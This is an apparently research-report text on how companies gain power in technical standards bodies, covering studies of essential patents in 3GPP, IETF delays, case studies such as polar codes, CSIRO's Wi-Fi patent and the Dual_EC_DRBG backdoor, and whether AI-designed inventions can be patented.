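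Because of the opposition, the published standard separates a strict version from one that allows older features, and an ISO/IEC committee took over maintaining it.

### ACT's cooperation with ETSI

A current dispute at ETSI concerns who may contribute and what they must promise about their patents. In June 2025 ACT | The App Association, which describes itself as a voice for small technology firms, announced that it had "officially joined" ETSI, although the members had not yet decided whether to admit it. Another version of its announcement, *Bringing the SME Voice to Digital Standards* (2025), refers only to an application.

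The French economics ministry and the national standards bodies of France and Sweden objected to ACT's application for ETSI membership, according to ip fray's *French ministry, national standards bodies oppose Apple-Google front's ETSI membership* (2025). One objection was enough to require a vote of ETSI's General Assembly, where ACT would have needed more than 70 percent. The objectors questioned ACT's reliability and whether it represented small firms. ip fray, which campaigned against the application, regards ACT as a front for Apple, ACT's main funder. ACT withdrew in December. ETSI (2025) described the outcome as a mutual understanding that a partnership would be better, and quoted ACT's founder as saying that small firms often lack the resources to take part.

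The dispute then moved to patent terms. ETSI requires a cooperation partner to have a compatible patent policy but does not define "compatible". Under ACT | The App Association's *Intellectual Property Rights Regulations* (2026), participants who declare nothing automatically promise FRAND licences. A participant can refuse to license a patent only if they declare it, developed it independently and did not intend it for the standard. If another participant successfully disputes these reasons, the refusing participant can lose the right to take part.

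These rules bind ACT's members only for work under the cooperation agreement. ip fray's *ACT's desire to cooperate with ETSI tests limits of FRAND policy compatibility* warns that a firm could therefore keep its FRAND promise at ETSI and behave differently elsewhere, but concedes that ETSI's directives do not clearly forbid this. It also questions whether ETSI had seen the policy when it assessed the agreement, but does not establish a breach. The automatic promise is stricter in one respect than ETSI's own policy, which requires ETSI to ask the patent owner for a promise.

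### What limits capture

Unlike these disputes, most committee decisions attract no organised opposition, and formal votes are rare even in 3GPP, where a lot of money is at stake. According to Simcoe's *Governing the Anti-commons* (2013), the American National Standards Institute accredits a standards body only if it has open participation, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus decisions. Simcoe, who has consulted for Apple and Microsoft on related issues, also argues that an open process helps persuade manufacturers to adopt a standard. A body that lets one company take over risks losing manufacturers' trust.

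Competitors also watch each other, and in the 802.20 case their appeals led to a suspension, new officers and a new voting system in little more than a year. Antitrust law takes longer (the Supreme Court decided Allied Tube eight years after the meeting), but the threat of triple damages may have deterred others from trying the same thing.

A small firm may not have the money to use safeguards such as appeals and lawsuits, and a large firm can use appeals to delay a competitor.

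### What engineering knowledge is enough for

Someone who knew only the engineering could do part of this work. The plastic tubing company, for example, won over a technical panel with field demonstrations. People can also shape a standard by finding a real flaw or writing a clear first draft.

Most of the other powers depend on predicting what people will do. A chair has to judge which objections will last, and whoever drafts a compromise has to know what each company will accept. The steel companies needed no engineering to win their vote. The neutral participant in Farrell and Simcoe's model knows nothing about the quality of the designs, but knows how much each side stands to gain and how long it will hold out.

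Ignorance of tactics is not always a disadvantage. A would earn $80 million if its engineers saw that B's design was better and gave way on the first day, but only $65 million from the same share if it held out for two years and then lost. However, a competitor that expected A to give way to any better design would have a reason to exaggerate its test results, and some exaggerations are hard to detect from the engineering alone.

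## How far technical merit decides whose patents enter a standard

Several economists have used patent records to test whether standards committees choose the best inventions or favour the companies that participate most. Most of this work covers 3G and early 4G mobile standards. It suggests that merit and participation both help a patent enter a standard, but the evidence for its best-known conclusion, that participation matters more, is weaker than it appears.

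### Merit and involvement in a 3G standard

*An empirical study on the determinants of essential patent claims* (Bekkers, Bongard and Nuvolari, 2011) compares 752 US patents that companies had declared essential to W-CDMA, the most successful 3G standard, with 9,562 that had not been declared essential to it. The second group is a random sample from the same technical classes and the same period, 1979 to 2003.

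To measure merit, they counted forward citations, which are references to a patent in later patents. They divided each count by the average for patents filed in the same year, because older patents have had more time to collect citations. They measured involvement by the number of 3GPP work items the patent's owner supported and by the owner's voting weight at ETSI, which depends on how much telecommunications revenue the owner has.

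| Measure | Average for declared patents | Average for the others | Odds of being declared, per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, relative to the year's average | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 to 1.4 times higher |
| 3GPP work items the owner supported | 16.2 | 7.3 | 1.8 to 2.5 times higher |
| Owner's voting weight at ETSI | 27.9 | 12.0 | 1.7 to 2.6 times higher |

The last column converts the study's coefficients into odds, which are the chance that a company declared the patent divided by the chance that it did not. A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average. It is about 11 for work items, and for citations about twice the number an average patent receives. The ranges come from models with different control variables, and involvement had the larger effect in every model.

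There are two reasons to doubt that ranking. First, the study explains which patents companies declared, and ETSI requires only its members to declare patents. A company's participation could therefore put its patent on the list without helping to get the method adopted. Second, the random patents come from broad classes such as "multiplex communication", which cover much more than mobile phones. A company that supports many 3GPP work items probably does more of its research on mobile networks, so more of its patents will be relevant to W-CDMA.

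Researchers can also count work items accurately, but citations are a noisy measure of merit, and noise in a measure makes its effect look smaller than it is. Merit could therefore matter as much as involvement and still appear to matter less in this comparison.

Qualcomm, the largest owner, is an exception to the general result. It held 208 of the 752 declared patents but was not active in ETSI when ETSI chose the basic technology. Its declared patents had about 3.2 times the average number of citations, more than those of any other large owner. Most of the competing 3G proposals relied on the same Qualcomm technology, so the committee could hardly have avoided it. When Bekkers, Bongard and Nuvolari removed Qualcomm's patents from the data, the effect of citations shrank and the effect of involvement grew.

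### What citations can and cannot measure

A patent with many citations has usually been useful to later inventors, or has given patent examiners a reason to narrow later claims. A standards committee needs to know how much better a method is than the alternatives, which citations don't measure. Inventors may build on a patented method for years even though another would have served the standard just as well. A small correction that stops phones from dropping calls may get hardly any citations.

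Citations also do not always show what inventors knew. Kang and Motohashi mention a study in which examiners had supplied all the citations in 40 percent of US patents, and a survey in which 60 percent of inventors had not known about the patents that their own cited.

A more serious problem is that adoption can attract citations, since engineers do more work on a method once every phone has to use it. Kang and Motohashi found that more than 70 percent of the citations to declared patents came before the declaration. But companies often declare patents years after the committee has made its choice, so some of those earlier citations may still have resulted from adoption. For the W-CDMA patents, the declaration came an average of seven years after the patent application.

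In 2008, Rysman and Simcoe tried to separate merit from the effect of adoption by comparing citations before and after owners disclosed their patents. They concluded that standards bodies both choose important technologies and make them more important. Bekkers, Catalini and colleagues later repeated the test in their study of disclosure rules and reached much the same conclusion. Even before they were declared, declared patents received about 1.3 more citations a year than random patents of the same class and age, a large difference given that the average patent in the comparison received 2.3.

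The increase after disclosure was much smaller, at most 0.34 citations a year across all 13 standards bodies. The rise began in the year before the formal disclosure, which makes sense if people in the committee already knew what it would choose.

This is the best statistical evidence that merit matters, since most of the difference in citations existed before disclosure. It does not show that merit matters more than involvement, because companies active in committees may own more of the heavily cited patents.

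### Inventors who go to the meetings

Kang and Motohashi studied individual inventors instead of companies. They collected 30,334 US patent applications from InterDigital, Nokia, Qualcomm and Samsung, which together held about 70 percent of the declared 3G patents in their data. They matched the inventors' names against the 1999 to 2009 attendance lists of RAN1, 3GPP's physical-layer group. About 280 attendees were among the inventors.

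Patents with an attendee among their inventors were about three times as likely to be on ETSI's list. But attendees' patents also had more citations at all four companies, so part of the difference may be because companies send their better engineers. The effect of attendance remained when Kang and Motohashi controlled for citations and the company's strength in the technical field.

Another comparison covered only inventors who had attended RAN1 at some point. Patents they filed between their first and last meetings were more likely to become essential than those they filed before or afterwards. So the advantage of attendees cannot come only from their being better inventors than people who never go. It could still come from a change of job, since a company may start sending an engineer to RAN1 when it moves her to a project the standard needs. Her patents would then become more relevant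 even if she never spoke at a meeting.

They found no consistent support for their argument that delegates should bring several solutions to a problem. They tested it using the number of patents an inventor had filed in the previous year, which is a crude measure because ten patents may concern ten different problems.

### Patents filed just in time

If attending standards meetings helps companies obtain essential patents, the dates of their patent applications might track the meeting dates. Kang and Bekkers (2013), in *Just-in-time inventions and the development of standards*, tested this using 77 RAN1 meetings over about eleven years and the patents of the 939 people who attended them. Kang (2014), in *Patents in Standards and Innovation*, gives the weekly number of applications only for patents that their owners later declared essential.

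| Inventors | Seven days before a meeting | During a meeting | Other times |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who attended the meeting | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Colleagues who stayed at home | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Companies that took no part | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Attendees of standards meetings filed more than three times as many standard-essential patents per week just before a meeting as at other times. A company has good reason to file before it submits a proposal, however good the invention is, so the timing is not suspicious in itself.

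Kang and Bekkers studied 14,524 US patents by people who had attended at least one standards meeting. Owners later declared about 10 percent of the patents filed in the week before a meeting essential, compared with 6 percent of those filed at other times. Controlling for citations hardly changed the difference. Yet among the patents declared essential, those filed just before or during a meeting had markedly fewer citations than those filed at other times, although still more than comparable patents that nobody had declared.

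Kang and Bekkers infer that companies use meetings to bargain weaker inventions into the standard. Manufacturers did this more than companies that mainly license technology or supply components, and the companies that had dominated GSM did it more than newcomers. This bargaining could raise the cost of a phone without improving it.

The low citation counts may have a more innocent explanation. An engineer preparing for next week's meeting will probably work on a narrow problem that the committee has just identified. The solution is more likely to fit the standard but less likely to interest anyone outside it. For example, a patent on the timing of a control message could be useful to the committee and still have few citations.

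Companies that took no part in the meetings also had a small peak in patent applications, but during the meetings rather than before them. They could read proposals online as soon as others submitted them, combine the ideas and apply for a patent. Kang and Bekkers mention a case in which patent examiners received four identical preliminary applications from different companies on the same day. At the time, examiners did not count meeting documents as prior art, the earlier knowledge that can defeat a patent application. The European Patent Office has since begun working with standards bodies to include these documents.

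Kang and Bekkers conclude that late filing does not help absent companies, because they have nobody at the meeting to bargain for them. Their data cannot really show this, since all 14,524 patents came from people who had attended. Absent companies owned 260 of the 1,856 declared patents in the sample, or 14 percent. Some of them may have attended other 3GPP groups, so the share for complete outsiders is probably lower.

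All these mobile datasets stop before 5G. By August 2009, RAN1 already had 310 delegates at a meeting, far more than in its early years, and attendance may have a different effect in a larger and more competitive committee.

### Allies outside the committee

Companies also build support away from the meetings. In a 2008 study of 3GPP, Aija Leiponen found that alliances with other members outside the committee and active roles in the technical groups were both important to companies' success in the committee. The link between alliances and success is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, because a company with good technology will have little trouble finding allies.

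In *Patent Assertion in Standard Development*, an early draft with preliminary results, Jones, Leiponen and Vasudeva later identified six firms that license or sue over patents essential to mobile standards but contribute nothing to the specifications. Together they owned about 400 such patents. The draft tracks how many documents pairs of 3GPP members wrote together from 2005 to 2012.

The number of change requests in the working group concerned had usually been falling when one of the six sued. It then rose again, and the sued companies began writing proposals with new partners. Jones and his co-authors had predicted that these companies would try to develop alternatives to the patented methods. The timing fits that prediction, but the lawsuits tended to concern working groups that had recently been very busy, and activity there might have recovered anyway. If the prediction is right, a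 patent owner outside the committee can change what the committee works on by suing, though probably in a way that makes the owner's patents less valuable.

### Delay at the IETF

Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, measured how much commercial interest slows the IETF. He followed 2,601 drafts that its working groups received between 1993 and 2003. Over roughly this period, the share of participants from private companies grew from about half to more than 80 percent. Simcoe's "suit-to-beard" ratio is the share of email domains on a working group's mailing list that ended in .com or .net.

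Commercial groups might be slow because their technology is complicated. To allow for this, Simcoe compared standards with the IETF's informational and experimental documents. These go through the same publication process, often in the same group, but the IETF does not endorse them, so companies have little reason to fight over them.

Each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to these other documents. At that rate, a 30-point rise adds nearly eight months to a process that took a little over two years on average. Other versions of the calculation gave between 5.4 and 12.3 days per point. The delays were longest for applications such as messaging, where companies already had products to protect.

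Authors from universities and non-profit organisations faced an extra delay of about five months. Simcoe suggests that they have less to trade. Unlike a company, a professor who has come to the IETF with one protocol cannot offer a rival a patent licence or support its proposal in another group. When Simcoe compared only documents from the same working group, the extra delay fell to three months and could have been due to chance, but for university authors alone it stayed at about six months.

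These figures measure delay only among drafts that the IETF eventually published, so they don't show how often drafts were rejected. They also don't show whether the slower standards were worse. In earlier versions of the paper, Simcoe found that slower standards later received more citations. Perhaps the arguments improved them, or perhaps people argue more about important standards.

### Why attendance might help

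Companies that attend committee meetings could get more of their patents into a standard for three reasons. Their delegates may have influence, because they can argue for a method and trade support for it. Delegates may also learn what the standard will need and invent it before others do. Or companies with good technology may be the ones that attend, in which case attendance itself adds little.

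The studies give some support to each of these explanations. Influence would explain why patents filed just before meetings get into standards despite their low citation counts. Bekkers, Bongard and Nuvolari suspect that delegates in small groups let each other's patents through, and they cite a study in which existing members of patent pools could get lower-value patents accepted more easily than outsiders could.

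Information would explain why companies absent from a meeting file patents while it is under way. It would also explain why applicants amend essential patents more often than other patents, presumably to fit the draft standard, and why essential patents stay pending for longer. Kang and Motohashi attribute both findings to Berger, Blind and Thumm.

Existing strength would explain Qualcomm's position in W-CDMA. Kang and Motohashi also found that manufacturers' essential patents tended to be in fields where the companies already held a high share of patents. A study by Dokko and Rosenkopf, which Kang cites, found that companies with patents have more influence on committee decisions, so good patents may lead to influence as well as result from it.

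### Studies that could separate the explanations

None of these studies can show how much each explanation contributes. To find out, researchers would need cases in which a company had one of these advantages without the others.

3GPP's guests get the committee's information but cannot argue for a proposal. If their later inventions entered the standard as often as those of comparable members, information would matter more than influence.

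Researchers could also study accidental absences, such as when a delegate cannot get a visa and misses the meeting at which the group discusses her company's proposal. Her absence doesn't change the proposal's quality, and her company still receives the documents, so a lower success rate in such cases would point to influence. Researchers would need many of these cases and would have to check that no colleague had taken the delegate's place.

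A third approach is to follow inventions that companies made before they joined 3GPP. The inventors could not have used inside information, but their lawyers could have rewritten the patent claims later, so it would be better to track the method than the patent. Researchers could also look at cases where several companies propose nearly the same thing, so merit is equal, and see whose wording the group uses as its starting point.

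Any of these would be more convincing with a better measure of merit than citations. Many proposals come with simulation results, and independent engineers could rerun the simulations. They could also rate old proposals without knowing who wrote them or which were accepted.

### A contributor who never attends

If attending meetings helps because it gives people influence, a design with nobody there to defend it will sometimes lose to a slightly worse one, and improving it further may not help much. The remedy is to send a delegate, whom the operator of a restricted design system would have to supply.

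If attending meetings matters mainly for the information it provides, absence is less of a handicap, because 3GPP publishes its meeting documents. An operator could turn the committee's unsolved problems into ordinary engineering tasks for the system, but would still miss what delegates tell each other informally. Published patents also help, since Kang and Motohashi found that applications citing earlier essential patents were more likely to become essential themselves.

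If existing strength is the main cause, a good enough design will enter a standard even if its owner does not help write it. WiLAN, one of the six firms in the draft by Jones and his co-authors, is close to an example of this. Two scientists at the University of Calgary founded it in 1992, and it developed radio techniques that became part of Wi-Fi. WiMAX later used related techniques, which then reached 4G, although WiLAN did not help write 3GPP's specifications. The draft calls this route "somewhat fortuitous", and it took more than a decade.

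Qualcomm is a less clear example. It was not active in ETSI at the decisive moment, but it was not an industry outsider either. According to Kang, it had already built a commercial phone system on its technology in the 1990s, and that system had become a standard, IS-95, whose users paid Qualcomm licence fees.

Both companies worked on basic radio techniques for which a committee had few good substitutes. But most of a standard consists of smaller choices, such as the value of a timer, where several options would work about equally well. A committee can't decide those on merit, so attendance at meetings probably matters more.

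## Cases in which the designer and the holder of power were different

Technical work often benefits someone other than the people who did it. Each of the four well-known cases below involves a design or discovery, someone who brought it into an institution, and someone who gained from it. We can also judge roughly what would have happened if no one had brought it in.

### Polar codes in 5G

Radio links corrupt some of the bits sent over them, so transmitters add extra bits that let the receiver correct the errors. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, the highest rate at which data can be sent with as few errors as desired, but he did not supply a practical code that reached it. Arıkan (2008) described polar codes in *Channel polarization*. According to *Partially Polarized Polar Codes* (2026), they were the first explicit family of codes proven to reach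 the capacity of a broad class of channels with efficient encoding and decoding. Erdal Arıkan was a professor at Bilkent University in Ankara, and Turkey's research council and the European Commission helped fund his work.

*Design of Polar Codes in 5G New Radio* (Bioglio, Condo and Land, 2018) explains the idea using a channel that either delivers a bit correctly or loses it. Suppose the channel loses half the bits. To convey two bits, A and B, the transmitter sends one bit that is 1 if A and B differ and 0 if they are the same, and then sends B itself. The receiver works out A first, which requires both transmitted bits, so it fails 75 percent of the time. Once it has A, it can recover B from either transmitted bit, so it fails only when both are lost, or 25 percent of the time.

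This step in effect turns two equally bad channels into a worse one and a better one. Repeating it produces four channels, which fail about 94, 56, 44 and 6 percent of the time. Arıkan proved that if the process continues, almost all the channels become either nearly perfect or nearly useless, and the share of nearly perfect ones approaches the capacity, which is one half in this example. The transmitter sends data on the good channels and fixed bits, which the receiver already has, on the bad ones.

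The code still needed work before phones could use it. The proof concerns ever longer codes and guarantees nothing about a code of fixed length, according to *Demystifying 5G Polar and LDPC Codes* (2025). Control messages are short, and Bioglio and colleagues call the performance of Arıkan's original decoder mediocre at practical lengths. Ido Tal and Alexander Vardy, then both at the University of California San Diego, improved it by having the decoder keep several candidate messages until the end. Engineers working on the 5G standard added ways to produce codes of any length and a single ranking of 1,024 channels from worst to best, which works well enough in all radio conditions. Bioglio and colleagues think this ranking is probably the most lasting result of the standardisation work.

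Huawei (2018) says it began researching polar codes in 2010. By 2016 it was promoting them in 3GPP against two established types, turbo codes and LDPC (low-density parity-check) codes. That October, eight organisations warned of a "significant risk" in implementing polar codes, which no commercial product yet used (AccelerComm, Ericsson and others, *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data*, 2016). Test results did not settle the argument. Supporters of polar codes reported that these codes did best on blocks of about 80 to 1,000 bits, while supporters of an older convolutional code reported that it did best on blocks of 10 to 100 bits.

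The working group met again in Reno from 14 to 18 November. It chose LDPC codes for user data and polar codes for the control channels, which tell a phone when to listen and when to transmit. An attendee described this outcome in a comment on the blog 3G4G (2016). Signals Research's *The Politics of 5G Standardization* (2016), an analyst's report on the Reno meetings, calls it "an agreement of sorts". In 2018 Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, had to defend itself against online critics in China who said it had not supported Huawei in an earlier round.

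Arıkan had published the basic method, so nobody else could validly patent it, but companies and universities could patent improvements. Steven Levy reported in *Wired* in 2020 that Huawei owned more than two-thirds of the patent families on polar codes, though such a count does not show how many are essential. UC San Diego obtained a patent on Tal and Vardy's work in the month of the Reno meeting and licensed it to Samsung. That patent may not be essential, since mobile standards generally leave decoders to manufacturers. Arıkan, who received a medal from Huawei, later patented some refinements through his own company, but he is best known for the theorem.

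At the award ceremony, Arıkan said that without Huawei's directors and engineers, polar codes would not have gone from the laboratory to a standard in less than ten years. The occasion called for generosity, and his statement was only about how quickly polar codes were adopted. But 4G already had a convolutional code for control messages, and 3GPP would probably have kept an improved version of it for 5G if no large company had developed polar codes and argued for them.

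### CSIRO and Wi-Fi

In the early 1990s, John O'Sullivan and four colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, were trying to build a fast wireless network for offices. Indoors, radio signals bounce off walls and furniture, and the late echoes interfere with the data.

If a transmitter sends 12 million symbols a second, one after another, each lasts about 83 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). An echo that travels an extra 30 metres arrives 100 nanoseconds late and overlaps later symbols. If the transmitter instead sends 48 symbols at once on different frequencies, each can last 4,000 nanoseconds at the same overall speed, and the echo spoils only the first 2.5 percent of each symbol. The CSIRO group combined this with error correction and shuffled the bits so that losing one frequency did not wipe out a run of neighbouring bits.

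CSIRO applied for an Australian patent in 1992 and obtained a US one in 1996. The patent covered a combination of three techniques that engineers already used. The journalist Joe Mullin argued in *Ars Technica* in 2012 that CSIRO had therefore contributed much less to Wi-Fi than it claimed. The companies that challenged the patent settled before a jury could decide whether the combination was obvious.

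IEEE adopted the same combination in 1999 in 802.11a, a version of Wi-Fi. Lucent and the Japanese telephone company NTT had proposed the radio design. CSIRO's main formal act in the process was a 1998 letter, written at IEEE's request, promising to license the patent for 802.11a on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. IEEE later used the technique in the much more popular 802.11g and 802.11n and asked CSIRO for similar promises, but CSIRO did not give them.

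CSIRO made its money from the patent through lawsuits. From about 2003 it offered manufacturers a licence at up to $1.90 per device, with little success. In 2005 it sued Buffalo, a Japanese maker of Wi-Fi equipment, in Texas. The same year, Intel, Dell, Microsoft and others asked US courts to rule against the patent. In 2007 a judge ordered Buffalo to stop selling infringing products in the United States. Fourteen companies settled in 2009 for about A$200 million, and a second group, including the phone companies AT&T and Verizon, settled in 2012 for A$220 million. CSIRO received about A$430 million in total and put A$150 million of it into a research fund.

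Cisco's payments show how much difference the lawsuits made. Cisco had bought Radiata, an Australian start-up with a CSIRO licence, and paid just over $900,000 in royalties under that licence. CSIRO sued Cisco in 2011 over other products, and in 2014 a judge awarded CSIRO $16.2 million. An appeals court set the award aside the next year because the judge had not separated the value of the invention from the value it gained from being in the standard. The court required this separation even for products that CSIRO's promise to IEEE did not cover.

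Other companies took the Wi-Fi design through the committee without CSIRO's help, before the agency hired litigators. If it had never hired them, Wi-Fi would work as it does now, but CSIRO would have earned very little.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption software needs numbers that outsiders cannot guess, for instance to make keys. A computer usually collects a little true randomness and uses a generator to stretch it into a long stream. Dual_EC_DRBG was one such generator. It relied on two fixed points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object on which some calculations are easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. The standard printed both points for everyone to use.

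The points are harmless if someone picks them independently at random. But a person can instead choose a secret number and use it to calculate one point from the other. The resulting points look the same either way, and nobody else can work out the secret number. Anyone who knows the number needs only a short stretch of the generator's output to learn its internal state and can then predict later output, including any keys.

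The points came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's code-breaking and code-making agency, which also promoted the generator. ISO and IEC included it in a standard in 2005. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which by law must consult the NSA on such matters, did the same in 2006. In 2004, a NIST cryptographer had asked a colleague on the drafting group where one of the points came from. The colleague replied that the NSA had rejected generating it in a public, checkable way, and that he was not allowed to discuss this openly.

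The generator was technically poor. It was hundreds of times slower than the alternatives in the same NIST document, and by 2006 cryptographers had shown that its output was measurably not random. Two employees of Certicom, a Canadian cryptography company, had applied in 2005 for a patent on using such points to give a third party access. The NSA could benefit from the constants without a patent, as long as people used them.

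In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained the possible back door in a short talk at a cryptography conference. They stressed that they were not accusing anyone of planting it deliberately. NIST kept the generator in the standard. The standard let users generate their own points, but in practice government certification favoured the ones printed in it. The security company RSA had made the generator the default in a widely used software library. Reuters reported in 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that included this choice. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

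NIST changed its position only after *The New York Times* described documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, in September 2013. In one, the NSA claimed to have become the standard's sole editor. Within days, NIST advised against using the generator. It dropped the generator from a draft revision in 2014 and published the final revision without it in 2015.

Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA kept the secret number, but intruders later showed how valuable control of a constant could be. The network equipment maker Juniper used the generator in its firewalls, with its own point as the constant. In 2012 someone broke into Juniper's code and replaced that point, and the company did not announce this until 2015. Whoever chose the new point could probably read traffic that the firewalls encrypted, even though they had not designed the generator or attended any committee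 meetings.

Without the authority of NIST and ISO, and RSA's default setting, very few programmers would have chosen a slow generator with unexplained constants.

### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased AI models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics to resist future quantum computers.

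Governments had acted before the companies identified themselves. On 2 December, the NSA (2026) told operators of the most sensitive US government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, citing disclosures by AI companies it did not name. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, gave their backing the same day in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*. On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that his agency had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that Bitcoin fell sharply and shares in cybersecurity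 companies rose sharply.

The public part of this took less than a week, but the discoveries date from "recent months" and the companies are not publishing an exact timeline, so the agencies' response time is unknown. The agencies were also speeding up existing plans. Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that a rule requiring quantum-resistant algorithms in new national security purchases was already due to take effect on 1 January. Britain kept its timetable, which requires the highest-priority systems to move by the end of 2030. The clearest change was at Anthropic and OpenAI, which brought their migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

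Another finding from the same week had less effect. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack, found by unreleased models, on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance left those standards unchanged. The attack was not practical, and the agencies had no better replacement ready. For the older algorithms, they had a finished replacement standard and could tell people to switch to it quickly.

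The AI models gained nothing from this, while Anthropic and OpenAI gained a say in what the government disclosed and when. The two companies and the agencies now control who learns the details. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, credits the models with the discoveries, but the joint statement credits researchers who were testing them, so it is unclear how much guidance the models had. They were presumably general-purpose models with plenty of information about people, not restricted design systems, although a flaw in an algorithm is a mathematical fact unrelated to institutions.

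If nobody had reported the results, they would have stayed in the companies' test records until someone else found the same flaws. Anyone could instead have posted them online, where cryptographers could have checked them without trusting the source. That might have brought a faster reaction but also worse damage. Shumow and Ferguson's warning was correct and could be checked, yet NIST did not act on it for six years. They could show only that a secret number might exist, and they had a conference talk rather than a private channel to the agencies.

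### Comparing the cases

| Case | Technical work | Who carried it | Who gained | Likely result without the carrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar codes | Arıkan's code and proof | Huawei and its allies in 3GPP | Patent owners, mainly Huawei; Arıkan gained recognition | 5G control channels use an improved 4G code |
| CSIRO | A combination of radio techniques | Lucent and NTT in committee, CSIRO's lawyers in court | CSIRO | The same Wi-Fi, but little money for CSIRO |
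| Dual_EC_DRBG | A generator and two constants | The NSA, through NIST and ISO, and RSA | Anyone with the secret number, presumably the NSA; later, Juniper's intruders | Hardly anyone uses it |
| December 2026 | Weaknesses found with AI models | Anthropic, OpenAI and government agencies | The companies and agencies that control the details | No effect until someone else finds or publishes them |

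The designer and the beneficiary were most separate in the case of polar codes, where a professor did the mathematics and a manufacturer in another country built up the patents. CSIRO, by contrast, employed its inventors and collected the money itself. The NSA promoted Dual_EC_DRBG and probably held the secret, but NIST and ISO had the formal authority.

These cases are well known because technical work led to power in them, so they cannot show how often it does. Most papers on coding theory never reach a standards committee, and most contributions to 3GPP are only "noted". Choosing cases in which the designer and the beneficiary differed also leaves out companies such as Qualcomm, which developed its own technology and collected the royalties. The selection may also exaggerate the importance of carriers, because there are records of lawsuits and lobbying but almost none of sound corrections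 that a committee accepted without argument.

A single case can still disprove a general claim. CSIRO's royalties show that a patent owner need not have done much in the committee, and Dual_EC_DRBG shows that a standard can give someone power without a patent. In none of the four cases did technical work give anyone power before a person or organisation that understood institutions had acted on it. A researcher could check whether such cases exist, and how rare they are, by tracing what became of every channel-coding proposal that 3GPP received in 2016, including those from companies with no allies.

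## What an AI system may own, join and submit

An AI system cannot own a patent, join a standards body or chair a committee. Its designs can still become patents and standards if people submit them under their own names. How much those people must have contributed depends on the country and the standards body.

### Who counts as the inventor

A patent application has to name an inventor. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, tested this requirement with applications for a food container and a flashing emergency light. He named DABUS, an AI system he had built, as the inventor of both, said that no human had devised them, and claimed the right to the patents because he owned the system.

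In *Thaler v Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court held that an inventor must be a human being, because the patent statute calls inventors "individuals". The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents* (2023). It also rejected Thaler's argument that the owner of a machine owns what it invents, much as the owner of a tree owns its fruit. The court said the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed that he was the inventor and had used his AI system, DABUS, as a tool.

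Germany's Federal Court of Justice took roughly that route in June 2024. It agreed that only a human can be an inventor, but let Thaler name himself as the inventor and add that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. It considered a significant human influence on the result sufficient, and did not specify what form this influence must take.

These courts assumed that Thaler's account was true and ruled on its legal consequences, so none of them had to decide whether DABUS had invented anything.

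### How much a person must contribute

In February 2024 the US Patent Office told applicants that a person must have contributed significantly to every claim of an AI-assisted invention. It withdrew this guidance in November 2025 and now applies the same test whether or not AI was used, treating AI as a tool like laboratory equipment. A human must have conceived the invention, which in US law means forming a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A general goal or a research plan is not enough. If no human conceived the invention, it has no inventor and cannot have a valid US patent.

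The test is easy to apply when an engineer devises a method and uses AI only to simulate it, but harder when the AI system supplies the method. The table applies the US and German rules to the earlier example of a meter that must send its readings by radio when reception is poor, and only its first row is beyond serious dispute.

| What the engineer does | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Devises a method and has the system simulate it | She is the inventor | She is the inventor |
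| Takes a method from the system and changes it substantially | She is probably the inventor of the changed method | She is probably the inventor |
| Describes the problem and files the system's answer unchanged | Doubtful, because she may have had only a goal | She can probably name herself |
| Files a design for which the system also chose the problem | Probably nobody is the inventor | Unclear |

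The operator of a restricted design system would often fall in the third row, because she would give it an engineering problem and get back a finished design. Her lawyers could argue that she formed the complete idea when she read and understood the design, but the Thaler rulings do not settle whether that is enough to make her the inventor.

Patent offices seldom investigate whether the named inventor is the right one. The European Patent Office does not verify it, and the US office generally presumes it. An implementer facing a large royalty has more reason to check, and in a US lawsuit it could demand records of the engineer's prompts and the system's outputs. An owner of hundreds of such patents might then find that many are invalid.

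### Owning, licensing and suing

Only a legal person, meaning a human or an organisation that can hold legal rights and duties, can own a patent, grant a licence or sue. Patents usually pass from an inventor to an employer under a contract or by law. An AI system has no rights to pass on and cannot sign a contract, so it cannot grant a licence or make a FRAND promise. It also cannot sue, because a court needs a party it can order to pay costs.

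A company is a legal person, and its managers can let software make its decisions. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued that some US company statutes would allow software to control a company with no human members. Other lawyers dispute this. Even if he is right, the company, not the software, would own the patents, and someone would have to set the company up. A system that arranged this for itself would need a lot of information about company law, so it would not be a restricted design system.

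### Who may take part

ETSI's membership categories are for organisations such as manufacturers, universities and government bodies. ETSI sorts applicants by main activity and requires them to accept its directives. According to ETSI's *Delegate's Guide*, full and associate members may send delegates to attend technical meetings and submit contributions.

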